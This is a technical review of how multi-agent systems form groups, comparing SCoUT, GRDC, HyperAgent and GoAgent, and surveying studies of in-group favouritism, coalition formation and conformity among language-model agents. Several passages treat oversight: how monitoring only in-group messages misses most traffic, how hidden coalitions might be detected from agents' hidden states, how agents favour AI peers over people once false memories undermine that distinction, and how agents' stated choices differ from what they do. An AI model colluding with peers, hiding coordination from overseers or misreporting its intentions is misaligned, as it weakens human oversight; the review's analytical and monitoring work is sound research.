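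Training therefore does not favor one numbering of the groups over another. M groups have M! equivalent numberings (M × (M − 1) × … × 1), which is 24 for four groups, 3,628,800 for ten and about 2.4 × 10^18 for the twenty groups in SCoUT's largest Pursuit game. The random starting values of the prototypes determine which numbering a run ends up with.

The role numbers in GRDC's results look arbitrary. Gao and colleagues started with ten prototypes, numbered 0 to 9. After pruning, roles 0, 1, 3, 4 and 9 remained in Cooperative Navigation, roles 1, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 9 in Predator Prey, and roles 0, 2, 5 and 8 in a ten-a-side StarCraft battle. Role 0 in the battle has no connection with role 0 in Cooperative Navigation. A second training run on the same task could give the same job a different number.

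### Comparing the groups from two runs

A fair comparison has to ignore the numbers and look at which agents are together. The adjusted Rand index does this by counting pairs of agents. It takes the number of pairs that share a group in both runs, subtracts the number expected by chance, and divides by the largest value this difference could have:

index = (shared pairs − expected pairs) / (maximum pairs − expected pairs)

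Suppose there are T pairs of agents in all, and run 1 puts a of them together and run 2 puts b together. The number of pairs expected to be together in both runs by chance is a × b / T, and the maximum is taken as the average of a and b. The index is 1 for identical groups and averages 0 for random groups of the same sizes.

The table shows six agents after four imaginary training runs.

| Agent | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
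|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| F | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Same number as in run 1 | – | 0% | 17% | 67% |
| Adjusted Rand index with run 1 | – | 1.00 | 0.32 | −0.11 |

Run 2 has the same groups as run 1, with the group numbers swapped. In run 3, C joins D, E and F. Of the 15 pairs, run 1 puts six together and run 3 puts seven, so the expected overlap is 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8 and the maximum is 6.5. Four pairs are together in both runs (A–B, D–E, D–F and E–F), which gives a score of (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32. Run 4 swaps C and D and agrees with run 1 slightly less than expected by chance, although four of its six group numbers match. Comparing group numbers would have ranked the three runs in reverse order.

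Moving one agent lowers the index a lot here because the team is so small. With 100 agents in ten equal groups, the same change lowers it only to 0.98.

The index only works on hard groups, so an agent with weights of 0.51 and 0.49 counts the same as one with 0.99 and 0.01. For soft groups, it may be better to compare the two affinity matrices entry by entry, since renumbering the groups doesn't change the matrices.

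It is also hard to decide which agents to compare. SCoUT's pursuers start in random places and share one network, so pursuer 12 has no lasting traits that a second run could reproduce. Its group depends on what it has recently seen and heard. A fair test would give both trained teams the same recorded observations, let each team exchange its own messages about them, and then compare the groups.

*ExRole*, whose agents are language models, uses the adjusted Rand index to help choose the number of roles. It clusters the same encoded turns from several random starting points and favours a number of roles that gives well-separated clusters and a high index. This tests only the clustering step, because the encoder and the records of teamwork stay the same, so a high index wouldn't show that a newly trained team would develop the same roles.

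### What happens when training is repeated

SCoUT's 20 evaluation seeds vary only the test games, so they don't show whether retraining would produce the same groups. The error bars that Vora and colleagues report would be just as narrow if a second training run produced completely different groups.

GRDC's results come from four training runs per task, but Gao and colleagues report only the average performance, not whether the runs agreed on the roles. They list the surviving roles for each task, but the list doesn't show whether every run kept the same number. GoMARL's runs on the same map sometimes ended with different numbers of groups, so GRDC's runs may have differed too.

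Research on conventions provides better evidence that separately trained teams can differ. These studies compare agents' scores in cross-play, where they are paired with agents from other training runs, with their scores in self-play, where they play with their training partners. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, use a small game to illustrate the problem. Two players simultaneously choose one of three actions. They score 2 if both choose action 1 or both choose action 2, and −2 if one chooses action 1 and the other action 2. If either chooses action 3, they score 1.

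The best teams always score 2 with their own partners, but half of them settle on action 1 and half on action 2. Partners from two different teams then score 2 or −2 with equal probability, so they average 0. They would have done better with the safe action, which always scores 1. Self-play scores don't show this problem, because both kinds of team get the top score.

One remedy is a larger entropy bonus, which rewards agents for keeping their choices random during training. Forkel and colleagues proved that, for policies stored as tables, a large enough bonus leads idealised training to the same policy from any starting point. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, a bonus weight of 0.05 gave nearly perfect cross-play between separately trained networks. But in Yokai, a newer test game, a bonus large enough to make all the runs agree made them play extremely poorly.

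The same remedy can't fix the numbering of groups. An assignment that stays the same under every renumbering must give each group equal weight, so it doesn't separate the agents into groups.

Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether differences in code add to the differences between seeds. They used Other-Play, a training method designed to stop agents from relying on arbitrary conventions, to train 176 policies in Yokai, with eight seeds for each of 22 versions of the code. They discarded half of the versions because their policies played badly even with their own partners. Among the rest, cross-play scores averaged 4.89 between policies from the same version and 4.85 between policies from different versions, a difference well within the margin of error.

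This is more reassuring about code than about small numbers of runs. Wolski and colleagues found that cross-play scores cluster around several values instead of spreading around one average. In one version, three of the eight seeds were clearly weaker than the others, and 18 of the 28 pairings included at least one of them. If three in eight runs turn out this way, a researcher who trains only three teams has a 24 per cent chance of seeing no weak ones.

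Separate training doesn't always produce incompatible conventions. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that simulated drivers from five training runs did about as well with drivers from other runs as with drivers from their own. This may be because driving involves fewer arbitrary choices than a card game.

Cross-play would also be a poor test of SCoUT's groups. Each run learns its own meaning for the 96 numbers in a message, so pursuers from two runs might misunderstand each other even if both runs would group them identically. In Forkel and colleagues' game, the two players are partners under either convention, but they score four points less when each follows a different one.

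### Stability within a game

SCoUT redraws its groups every ten steps, but Vora and colleagues don't report how many agents change group each time. For each benchmark, they show frames from one game at the largest size and describe local subteams forming. The Pursuit game is probably not typical, because they list it as ending after 135 steps, while none of the 20 test games of that size ended with every evader captured within 500 steps.

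Gao and colleagues' chart of the StarCraft battle averages each agent's attacks over a whole game and shows each agent with one role. GRDC's agents choose a role at every step, so an average over the whole game doesn't show whether they switch.

The adjusted Rand index could also measure stability by comparing the groups at one regrouping with those at the next. In Battle, the comparison would have to leave out agents that died in between. Good groups should change when the situation does, so a single average would not be enough. It would be more useful to compare the index just after a capture with the index in quiet periods. If the groups change as much in quiet periods as after captures, most of the change is probably noise.

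### What a person can read from a group

Vora and colleagues note in their published abstract that the agents in SCoUT's games are all of one type. The groups therefore can't correspond to unit types the way GoMARL's groups did on one StarCraft map. A person has to work out a group's purpose from what its members do.

Gao and colleagues do this for GRDC. In Cooperative Navigation, agents with the same role tend to occupy neighbouring landmarks, and in Predator Prey they often chase the same prey. These descriptions cover where agents are as much as what they do. GRDC builds each agent's descriptor partly from its visible neighbours, so we would expect nearby agents to share a role even if the role had no clear purpose. The roles also overlap. In Predator Prey, the prototypes of roles 4, 5 and 8 lie close together, which Gao and colleagues attribute to predators chasing prey in the same areas.

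The StarCraft roles, whose members tended to attack the same enemies, are harder to interpret. This benchmark randomises the units, so enemy 3 may be a different type of unit in the next game. The analysis also leaves out movement commands, so it couldn't identify a role such as decoy, which depends on where an agent goes.

Some behaviour is easy to recognise in a replay. *R3DM* describes a battle between three Stalkers and five Zealots in which one Stalker draws enemies away at step 20, leaving a weaker force for its teammates to beat. That reading is convincing because luring is a familiar tactic, but the example covers one agent in one game and was chosen after the result was known.

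Names can make roles look more distinct than they are. *ExRole* scores each learned cluster against a set of role templates and gives the clusters different types where possible, so two clusters with very similar behaviour could receive different names and instructions. The names are still useful to the language models that follow them.

A stricter test would have people describe each role after watching some games, then use only those descriptions to identify agents' roles in other games. If they did no better than chance, the descriptions would fit only the games they had watched.

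### How many messages stay inside a group

The in-group message fraction is Vora and colleagues' main evidence that SCoUT's groups shape communication. They label each agent with its most likely group and calculate the share of messages whose sender and recipient have the same label. They compare this share with 1/M, the level they expect from random groups.

The fourth column below shows how many messages a member of the sender's group receives for each message an outsider receives, if all groups are the same size. The last column shows how large one group would have to be for random messages to produce the reported fraction, if the other groups were equal in size.

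| Game | In-group fraction | 1/M | Messages per member, relative to outsider | Largest group that would explain the fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle, 20 a side | 0.34 | 0.25 | 1.6 | 51% |
| Battle, 64 a side | 0.26 | 0.13 | 2.4 | 46% |
| Battle, 81 a side | 0.49 | 0.11 | 7.6 | 69% |
| Battle, 100 a side | 0.41 | 0.10 | 6.2 | 62% |
| Pursuit, 20 pursuers | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.3 | 44% |
| Pursuit, 40 pursuers | 0.32 | 0.13 | 3.3 | 54% |
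| Pursuit, 60 pursuers | 0.38 | 0.08 | 6.6 | 60% |
| Pursuit, 80 pursuers | 0.24 | 0.06 | 4.7 | 47% |
| Pursuit, 100 pursuers | 0.40 | 0.05 | 12.5 | 62% |

At every size, between 24 and 49 per cent of messages stay inside a group, so an overseer who monitored only the traffic within groups would miss more than half of all messages. An agent may still strongly favour its own group, because outsiders far outnumber members and can receive most of its messages even if each receives few.

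The comparison with 1/M is right only if the groups are equal in size. If messages go to random recipients, the chance that sender and recipient are both in a group with share p is p², so the overall chance level is the sum of the squared shares. For ten groups of 10 per cent, that is 10 × 0.1² = 0.10. For one group of 55 per cent and nine of 5 per cent, it is 0.55² + 9 × 0.05² = 0.325. In the second case, a reported fraction of 0.33 would be more than three times 1/M but about the same as random messaging would produce.

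Vora and colleagues don't report group sizes, so the true chance levels are unknown. Some of the results could be due to chance only if the groups were very uneven. With 100 pursuers, one group would have to contain 62 per cent of the team. With 20 pursuers, the groups could be much less uneven, since sizes of nine, four, four and three would give a chance level of 0.305, slightly above the reported 0.297.

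The balance penalty discourages unequal groups but doesn't rule them out. In the earlier example, where 70 of 100 agents had weights of 0.71 and 0.29 and the rest belonged entirely to group 2, the penalty was zero. Yet assigning each agent to its most likely group gives groups of 70 and 30, which raises the chance level from 0.50 to 0.58.

For hard groups, adding the unweighted balance penalty to 1/M gives the true chance level, because the sum of (p − 1/M)² over all groups is the sum of p² minus 1/M. Researchers could also shuffle the group labels among the agents many times, keep the messages as they are, and recount. This would preserve the group sizes and account for agents that receive an unusual number of messages.

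Messages that agents send to themselves could also inflate the fraction. SCoUT's policy scores all N agents, and Vora and colleagues describe all of them as eligible recipients. If that includes the sender, every message an agent sends to itself automatically counts as in-group.

The fractions vary surprisingly widely between team sizes. In Battle, the fraction almost doubles, from 0.26 with 64 agents to 0.49 with 81, although the number of groups rises only from eight to nine. The standard deviations across the ten test games are much smaller than this jump, at 0.009 and 0.032. Training was separate for each size, so the jump could come from the larger team or from ordinary variation between training runs. Repeating the training at one size would show which.

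### After the grouping module is gone

SCoUT discards its grouping module after training, so a deployed team has no list of groups for an overseer to inspect. Any group structure that remains is in how the policy network turns an agent's history into actions and recipients, and the overseer has to infer it from behaviour.

The in-group fraction doesn't show how much structure remains. Measuring it requires group labels, so Vora and colleagues must have run the grouping module alongside the policy, but they don't say whether the module's recipient bias was also active. If it was, the measurement includes the effect of a bias that is applied in training and removed at deployment; otherwise, it shows a preference the policy had learned itself. The code's documentation doesn't specify this, and the public repository omits the scripts that ran the experiments.

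The bias may have been active, at least in Pursuit. The policy scores recipients by their number, from 1 to N. As Vora and colleagues describe the game, a pursuer can see that a nearby cell holds a teammate but not which one, and the starting positions are random. Unless the messages reveal their senders' numbers or the code supplies extra information, a pursuer has no obvious way to tell which number its neighbour has. Yet its messages apparently go to its own group far more than 1/M of the time. The bias would explain this because it uses every agent's current group, though very unequal groups could also explain part of it.

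The test needs no new training. Running the same policy with the bias on and off, while using the grouping module only to label agents, would show how much of the preference persists in deployment.

### Finding groups from behaviour and hidden states

An overseer with the message log could try to reconstruct the groups from who writes to whom. In ten steps, 100 agents send at most 1,000 messages across 9,900 possible directed links, so most links carry none. With ten equal groups and an in-group fraction of 0.41, a link inside a group carries about 0.46 messages over those ten steps and a link between groups about 0.07, so a single message is weak evidence of who is grouped with whom. Collecting messages over a longer period gives more evidence but mixes groups that existed at different times.

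Movement can also reveal groups. Brammanayagam and Muniraj infer aircraft's roles and teams from their motion, without role labels. Their model keeps a shared memory of roles so that what it learns in one scenario can help in another. They also measure how early the model identifies a team's intention, since a correct answer after an attack is of little use. This kind of detection needs training data from similar missions, which an overseer may not have for groups that nobody expected.

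Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, instead record the activity in each agent's hidden layer and estimate the mutual information between every pair of agents, which measures how much one agent's activity reveals about the other's. They then divide the agents into groups where these links are weakest, and can divide each group again.

One experiment trained twelve small networks in three groups of four, with each group made up of two pairs. Agents earned more when their group chose the same action, with a bonus when their pair agreed. The first division of the agents kept every group intact in four of five training runs, and further divisions recovered all six pairs in every run. In another experiment, two agents swapped groups 40 per cent of the way through training. The average reward dipped, then returned to its old level, while the hidden activity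 revealed the new groups in all five runs.

These results are less impressive than they look, because the agents exchange no messages. Members of a group receive the same target signal, and this alone would make their hidden activity similar. The method may simply have detected which agents received the same signal, and it might have done so even before training. Testing untrained networks with the same inputs would check this. The swap might also have been visible in a record of which agents chose the same actions, though not in average reward.

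In a control experiment, Berg and colleagues trained twelve agents separately, each to imitate one of three fixed rules. Agents with the same rule chose the same action 98.4 per cent of the time without any contact. Clustering by behaviour recovered the three sets perfectly, with an adjusted Rand index of 1.00, while the hidden-state method scored 0.22 and found no meaningful boundary. Berg and colleagues call the behavioural result a false alarm. In the terms used here, the agents had three roles but no communication groups, so the result is a false alarm only if the overseer was looking for communication groups.

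The control worked only because each agent received its own random inputs during the measurement. When all the agents received the same inputs, the three sets reappeared in the hidden activity. Shared inputs are a serious problem for monitoring a live team, since neighbouring pursuers see many of the same cells. SCoUT could be tested by giving the agents unrelated observations while letting their messages through. Any remaining link between their hidden states would have to come from communication. Berg and colleagues also applied the method to a single language model reading about four people in teams, but this did not test for groups among several language-model agents.

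### Whether groups predict behaviour in new conditions

Groups are most useful to an overseer if they predict something that hasn't happened yet. SCoUT's published tests offer little evidence that its groups do, because each team played the same game at the same size as in training. *CORD* similarly criticizes earlier role methods, including ROMA, for using roles to improve cooperation in one fixed team. *CORD* instead trains its role assignment to work with unfamiliar teammates.

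Pursuit would allow a direct test of whether learned groups predict which agents will work together. The game credits every pursuer that takes part in a capture, so its records already show who cooperated. Researchers could take the groups at one moment and check whether members of the same group make the next capture together more often than other pairs do. They should compare this forecast with one based only on distance, since nearby pursuers are likely to catch evaders together anyway. Repeating the comparison on a map with different obstacles would show whether the groups still predict joint captures there.

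In a related test on language-model agents, *ExRole* separates the effect of a role from the effects of the agent holding it and that agent's turn in the conversation. The tendency to take certain actions varied with the role, not just with the agent or the turn, so the role is a useful predictor within question-answering tasks like those it was learned from. But each agent also receives its role as a written instruction, so the result partly measures how well a model follows its prompt.

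## How group membership changes the behaviour of language-model agents

The groups described so far are sets of weights inside small trained networks, and an agent in SCoUT never reads the name of its group. A language-model agent usually gets information about its group as text, such as a team label in its prompt, a role description or a log of what other agents did. This text can change its behaviour immediately, without any training.

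### Learning how to connect language models

Some systems learn the structure of a team of language models, though most learn individual links rather than groups. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, an October 2026 paper on diagnosing failures in such teams, describes GPTSwarm as optimising both the agents and their links, DyLAN as choosing which agents take part in each query, and AgentPrune as removing redundant links.

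*Behavioral Probes for Information Flow in LLM Swarms* (2026) describes a common way to learn the links between agents. The system gives each link a probability, runs the team with a few sampled graphs and adjusts the probabilities with REINFORCE. This avoids trying every possible graph. Five agents have 20 possible directed links and therefore about a million possible graphs, before excluding those with loops. The method suits language models because they exchange text, and gradients can't pass through text from one model to the next.

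*The Society of HiveMind* (2025) trained link probabilities in this way over 100 epochs and found that a baseline made training faster. It also tested teams in which some agents were made to answer maliciously. The performance of most untrained teams fell by 10 to 15 per cent, while that of the trained teams stayed stable.

Other systems calculate the links from the agents' features. *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses inner products, as LDSA does, but compares agents with each other instead of with prototypes. *Agent Q-Mix* (2026) borrows more directly from methods for small trained agents. It uses QMIX to train each language-model agent to choose among actions such as broadcasting, asking another agent, debating, checking with a tool and working alone.

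The closest relative of SCoUT is probably HyperAgent, which forms overlapping groups. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperAgent*, build them in five steps:

1. A text encoder turns each agent's model, role and tools into a vector of 384 numbers, and does the same for the task.
2. A network combines these vectors, starting from a simple chain of agents, and draws a new vector for each agent.
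3. A smaller network scores every pair of agents from their two vectors and the task's. HyperAgent adds random noise to each score, divides by a temperature and converts the result into an affinity between 0 and 1.
4. A further calculation simplifies the table of affinities and pulls it towards the starting chain.
5. Each agent forms a group with the two others for which it has the highest affinity.

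Five agents therefore form up to five different groups of three, and an agent can belong to several at once.

The third step uses the two-option version of the Gumbel-softmax, which adds noise of log(u / (1 − u)) to a pair's score, where u is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose the score is 1. If u is 0.4, the noise is −0.41 and the total is 0.59. Dividing by HyperAgent's temperature of 0.01 gives 59, so the affinity is practically 1. If u is 0.2, the total is −0.39 and the affinity is practically 0. The affinity is high in 73 per cent of draws.

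HyperAgent keeps this temperature fixed during training instead of lowering it. Such a low temperature makes gradients vanish, but this matters less than it would in SCoUT because HyperAgent learns by sampling ten structures and reinforcing those that lead to correct answers.

With five GPT-4 agents, HyperAgent averaged 91.77 per cent on six tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. Replacing the groups with pairwise links lowered the average to 89.33 per cent, and using a fixed structure lowered it to 90.44, so learning the structure added only 1.33 points. The paper's two scores for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, differ by more than that, with 95.07 per cent in the abstract and 96.57 in the results table.

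*GoAgent* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses something closer to prototypes. GPT-4 proposes a list of expert groups, for example 16, each with a name, a set of roles and fixed internal links. One is a "Code Debugging Group" in which a code reviewer, a syntax checker and a logic validator work in sequence. A text encoder turns each group's description into a vector. For a new task, a network summarises the task and the groups chosen so far, compares that summary with every group's vector, and uses a softmax to pick the next group. It stops when it picks a special end marker.

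GoAgent makes the same comparison as LDSA, but uses it to choose whole teams for a task rather than a subtask for an agent. Each group's vector comes from a written description, so people can also read what the group is for. However, GoAgent cannot create a group that is not on its list.

| | SCoUT | HyperAgent | GoAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system compares | Agents with prototypes | Agents with each other | The task with described groups |
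| Who belongs to a group | Agents with similar descriptors | An agent and its two closest partners | Roles that GPT-4 listed |
| What trains the choice | Reward, predicted value and message usefulness | Correct answers from sampled teams | Examples of small teams that succeeded |

GoAgent averaged 93.67 per cent on three tests, compared with 91.46 when it chose individual roles instead of groups and 78.03 for a single model. Most of the gain over a single model therefore doesn't depend on groups. Neither paper reports a test with randomly chosen groups. But in GoAgent's wider comparison, random links between individual agents averaged 85.33 per cent, compared with 82.16 for linking all agents.

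Other studies have tested what learned links contribute. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) removes links one at a time and measures how the result changes, then trains a model to predict which links are worth keeping. *Multi-Agent Design* (2025) compared its method with GPTSwarm and found that optimising the graph mainly saved computation by removing links from a fully connected team, while improving the prompts did more for accuracy.

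### A game in which agents choose their groups

In all these systems, a separate program decides who works with whom. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) lets the agents choose. Its LLM Coalition Formation Game is a hedonic game, meaning that each agent's preferences depend only on who is in its own group. Each agent has scores for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. A group's value is the average of its best score in each skill, minus a coordination penalty of 0.15 × k^1.3 for k members, and the members share this value equally.

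A division into groups is Nash-stable if no agent would do better by joining another group or working alone. Such a division does not always exist. For example, in a game with one skill, agent H scores 1 and agent L scores 0.4. Alone, H gets 0.85 and L gets 0.25, and together they get 0.32 each. L gains by joining H when they are apart, and H gains by leaving when they are together, so neither division is stable.

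Guo and colleagues proved that a stable division exists, and that an algorithm can find one quickly, under four conditions:

- Any two groups an agent could be in are either equally valuable to that agent or differ by at least a gap, δ.
- Any move that benefits the agent making it also raises the total value of all the groups.
- Replacing a member with one at least as good at every skill never lowers a group's value.
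- Agents reliably recognise the better group whenever the difference exceeds ε, and ε is less than half of δ.

The proof is that each move raises the total value by more than some minimum amount, and the total can't rise forever, so the moves must stop. But the models tested don't meet the last condition. The gap was about 0.08, so ε had to be below 0.04, and estimates of ε ranged from 0.14 for Claude 3 to 0.22 for Llama 3.

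A second theorem, for less reliable agents, gives a lower bound on the chance of stability, based on how often an agent repeats its answer when asked the same question again. For six agents, Guo and colleagues calculated a bound of 0.86⁵ × 0.98¹⁰ × 0.90, or about 35 per cent. The first factor covers five difficult decisions and the second covers ten easy ones. The 0.90 is an estimate from the experiment. The theorem's own formula gives only 0.38, which would lower the bound to about 15 per cent.

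The experiment used two agents each from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. The agents saw a question and the current groups, and one agent could move in each round, for up to 30 rounds. The experiment tested six methods, with 400 runs each. With a plain prompt, the agents reached a stable division in 41.8 per cent of runs. Asking them to reason step by step raised this to 58.4 per cent, and asking them to compare skills, gaps and coordination costs raised it to 73.2 per cent. The share of stable runs fell from 82.3 per cent with four agents to 57.2 per cent with ten.

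These percentages come from asking the agents whether they wanted to move. Under the game's formula, with the published skill scores, each agent gets between 0.51 and 0.57 alone, less than 0.20 in any pair and less still in larger groups. The only stable division is therefore six agents working alone, yet the groups averaged 2.1 members. Agents often said they were content in groups that, according to the formula, they should have left. This fits Guo and colleagues' view that stability depends more on consistent answers than on good ones, but it means that a stable coalition may be a poor choice for its members.

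### What a label does when giving has a cost

Guo and colleagues' agents had reasons to prefer some partners, because the agents had different skills. In Henri Tajfel's minimal-group experiments of around 1970, people had no such reasons, since the groups were arbitrary, but they still favoured members of their own group. Several studies have reported the same behaviour in language models.

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, separated the effect of group labels from the effect of what agents have seen. Each society had eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other. A log recorded what each agent gave and received, and which group everyone belonged to. Afterwards, Chen tested each agent in separate one-off decisions that differed in a single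 respect, such as whether the agent could see its log or the labels. The study used fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models in about 4,400 societies, with 3.3 million model calls.

Chen measured favouritism as the points an agent gave to its own group's candidate minus the points it gave to the other candidate. An agent that keeps four points, gives four to its own group's candidate and gives two to the other has a favouritism of 2. The label effect is the favouritism that a visible label adds when the agent has no history. The history effect is the favouritism that the log adds when the labels are already visible.

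The agent had to give away all ten points in one version of the task and could keep some in the other. For GPT-4.1 mini, the label effect fell from 6.23 points to 1.84 when the agent could keep points, while the history effect rose from 0.42 to 3.77. For the twelve models with a large label effect, the median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2. When agents could keep points, the history effect was between about 3.5 and 8 points on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models.

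The wording of the free version seems to encourage favouritism. Deleting the sentence "you receive nothing either way" reduced the share of decisions that gave one agent all ten points from more than half to a quarter. Adding the option to keep points reduced it to zero.

History also affected how agents treated two newcomers that had group labels but no record. For GPT-4.1 mini, this effect was 3.49 points, almost as large as the effect towards agents with a record. More rounds generally strengthened the effect, although two models reached their ceiling after only two rounds.

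Part of the history effect may come from agents giving more away. On most models, agents kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points without a history, but at most 2.8 with one. For example, an agent without a history might keep six points, giving three to its own group and one to the other. With a history, it might keep one and give 6.75 and 2.25. Its favouritism would rise from 2 to 4.5, although its own group gets three quarters of the points given away both times. The average favouritism in points therefore doesn't show by itself how much more strongly an agent prefers its group.

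### Agents that copy what they have seen

Chen's next experiment gives better evidence of how history affects the agents. It replaced the real logs with scripted ones and hid the labels, so agents had to recognise the candidates by name. In the polarised script, each group favoured itself. In the egalitarian script, everyone divided the points equally. In the reversed script, the agent's own group favoured the other group. The table gives favouritism in points out of ten, and giving was costly in every column except the first.

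| Model | Label effect, free giving | Label effect | History effect, live play | Polarised script | Egalitarian script | Reversed script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 3.77 | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 | 5.57 | 8.23 | 1.18 | −8.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 7.75 | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 |
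| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 4.45 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 |

The egalitarian script brought favouritism close to zero, and the reversed script made it negative on every model. Greater generosity can't explain the reversal, so the agents must have been following the pattern in the log. Chen concludes that they conform to the behaviour they observe and use the label to extend it to strangers.

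GPT-6 Astra would have looked impartial in a test that used only live play. It divided the points equally in 590 of 592 replies, so its societies never produced any favouritism for it to copy. With a polarised script, its favouritism was 5.61. It was 0.23 when the script showed only Astra's own past favouritism, and 4.96 when the script showed only other agents' favouritism. Sonnet 5.5 behaved similarly. These models might therefore take sides if they joined an already divided population, even though a new population made up only of copies of them would not take sides. Opus 5.5 hardly copied favouritism towards its own group but did copy favouritism towards the other group.

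An individual's record can override the group pattern. In another script, each group favoured its own members, but the candidate from the agent's own group had been stingy to the agent and the outsider had been generous. The eleven stronger OpenAI models favoured the outsider, but the four smallest favoured the candidate from their own group.

Individual recognition also explains why favouritism sometimes persists without labels. In that case, giving the candidates new names reduced it to about zero on 14 of 15 models, whereas new names made little difference when labels were visible. Removing team names but leaving the agents' names in the log would therefore not remove the favouritism.

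Chen then tested what makes agents leave a group. When two members of an agent's group targeted it for five rounds and the others went along with it, 92 to 100 per cent of agents on 14 of 15 models gave up three points to leave. A public reprimand from the rest of the group did more to restore the victim's sense of belonging than an apology or the return of the points. When agents could join another group without giving up points, at most 10 per cent did so on 14 of the 15 models, even when that group was richer.

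Agents did not always do what they said they would. When the other group persecuted them and a neutral third team was available, none of the GPT-4.1 or GPT-6 Astra agents said they would leave, but all of them paid to leave. This is a reason for caution about Guo and colleagues' stability rates, which rely on stated preferences.

The size of Chen's effects depends on the prompt. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose removed the history effect from GPT-4.1 mini, though nine stronger models kept an effect of more than 2 points under all four wordings. A member who shared a prize with the group was treated better, but other members were not, contrary to one prediction. Chen takes this to mean that agents infer a norm from repeated behaviour and not from a single act.

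### Similar agents and wrong answers

Favouritism can also affect which answers agents believe. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a persona, such as a 35-year-old software engineer, and asked it a multiple-choice question. Two other agents, one with a similar persona (in-group) and one with a dissimilar persona (out-group), then offered conflicting answers, and the first agent answered again.

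In the main test, both peers gave wrong answers, so accuracy was no reason to trust one over the other. Lei and colleagues measured how often agents that had first answered correctly switched to each peer's answer. The table shows the difference between the two rates on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult knowledge and reasoning questions. The similarity gap is the in-group peer's similarity to the agent minus the out-group peer's.

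| Model | Smallest similarity gap | Largest similarity gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3 points | 20.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.0 points | 20.3 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0 points | 35.5 points |

The same preference made agents largely ignore good advice from dissimilar peers. At the largest gap, GPT-4o was right 52.8 per cent of the time when both peers were wrong. A correct answer from the dissimilar peer raised this to only 58.0 per cent, while one from the similar peer raised it to 87.0 per cent.

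The preference was weaker when the agent heard from only one peer. In that case, GPT-4o adopted a wrong answer 38.3 per cent of the time when the peer was similar and 30.8 per cent when the peer was dissimilar. Some of the larger difference seen with two peers therefore comes from making the agent choose between them.

Hiding the personas brought favouritism close to zero. Telling the agent to judge answers regardless of who gave them also reduced it, and worked better than two longer procedures that made the agent examine several points of view. Favouritism tended to be stronger in subjects where GPT-4o was less accurate; the correlation between accuracy and favouritism was −0.70 across 57 subjects.

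The design can't establish that this behaviour is "tribal", because a persona can also indicate expertise. In the sample prompt, the software engineer hears from a data scientist and an artist, and trusting the data scientist on a technical question would be reasonable. A fairer test would give the first agent an artist's persona and ask the same question. If it trusted the other artist over the data scientist, expertise would be a poor explanation. The prompts also told agents to answer without showing their reasoning, so the results may not apply to agents that work through a problem first.

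### When the other group is human

The group label that matters most for safety may be the one that separates AI agents from people. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested this label in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, using 64 agents based on GPT-4o mini, each playing a school student. Each agent chose one of 13 columns in a table, which set how many points two other students received. Column 7 gave both students equal points. When the two students came from different groups, lower-numbered columns favoured the agent's own group.

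The three tables differed in how much the other student lost for each point the favoured one gained. In the "double-penalty" table, for example, column 1 gave one student 12 points and took 21 from the other.

| Table | Two students from the agent's own group | One from each group, all AI agents | One from each group, other group described as human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double penalty | 6.78 | 4.67 | 6.73 |
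| Equal penalty | 6.84 | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| Half penalty | 6.78 | 2.84 | 6.95 |

The first two columns of figures come from the setting in which every participant was an AI agent. Agents clearly favoured their own group, but the favouritism vanished when the prompt described the other group as human. No people took part, so the experiment tested only the agents' response to that description. Favouritism returned when false entries in the agents' stored profiles and memories undermined their belief that the other group was human. A filter on unverified claims about identity removed the favouritism again.

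The half-penalty table probably exaggerates the favouritism. Its two end columns give the highest combined total, 5 points, compared with −4 in the middle. An agent that maximises the total has to favour one student, and the label may only determine which one. The double-penalty result is better evidence, because favouring one student there lowers the total.

Wang and colleagues' agents gave up nothing by allocating points. In Chen's study, which tested the same model, GPT-4o mini, the label effect fell from 2.72 to 1.53 points when agents could keep points. Wang and colleagues' agents might therefore show less favouritism if favouring their own group meant giving something up. It is also uncertain whether describing the other group as human would still protect it if agents could gain at people's expense.

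### Are these effects real?

One objection is that these behaviours come from the design of the experiments rather than from interaction between agents. Chen cites an audit by Zhou and colleagues, which found that 90 per cent of studies of language-model societies broke at least one principle of valid design, and reports that most collective effects vanished or reversed under proper controls. Chen's own result with free giving supports this objection, since one change to the task removed most of the label effect.

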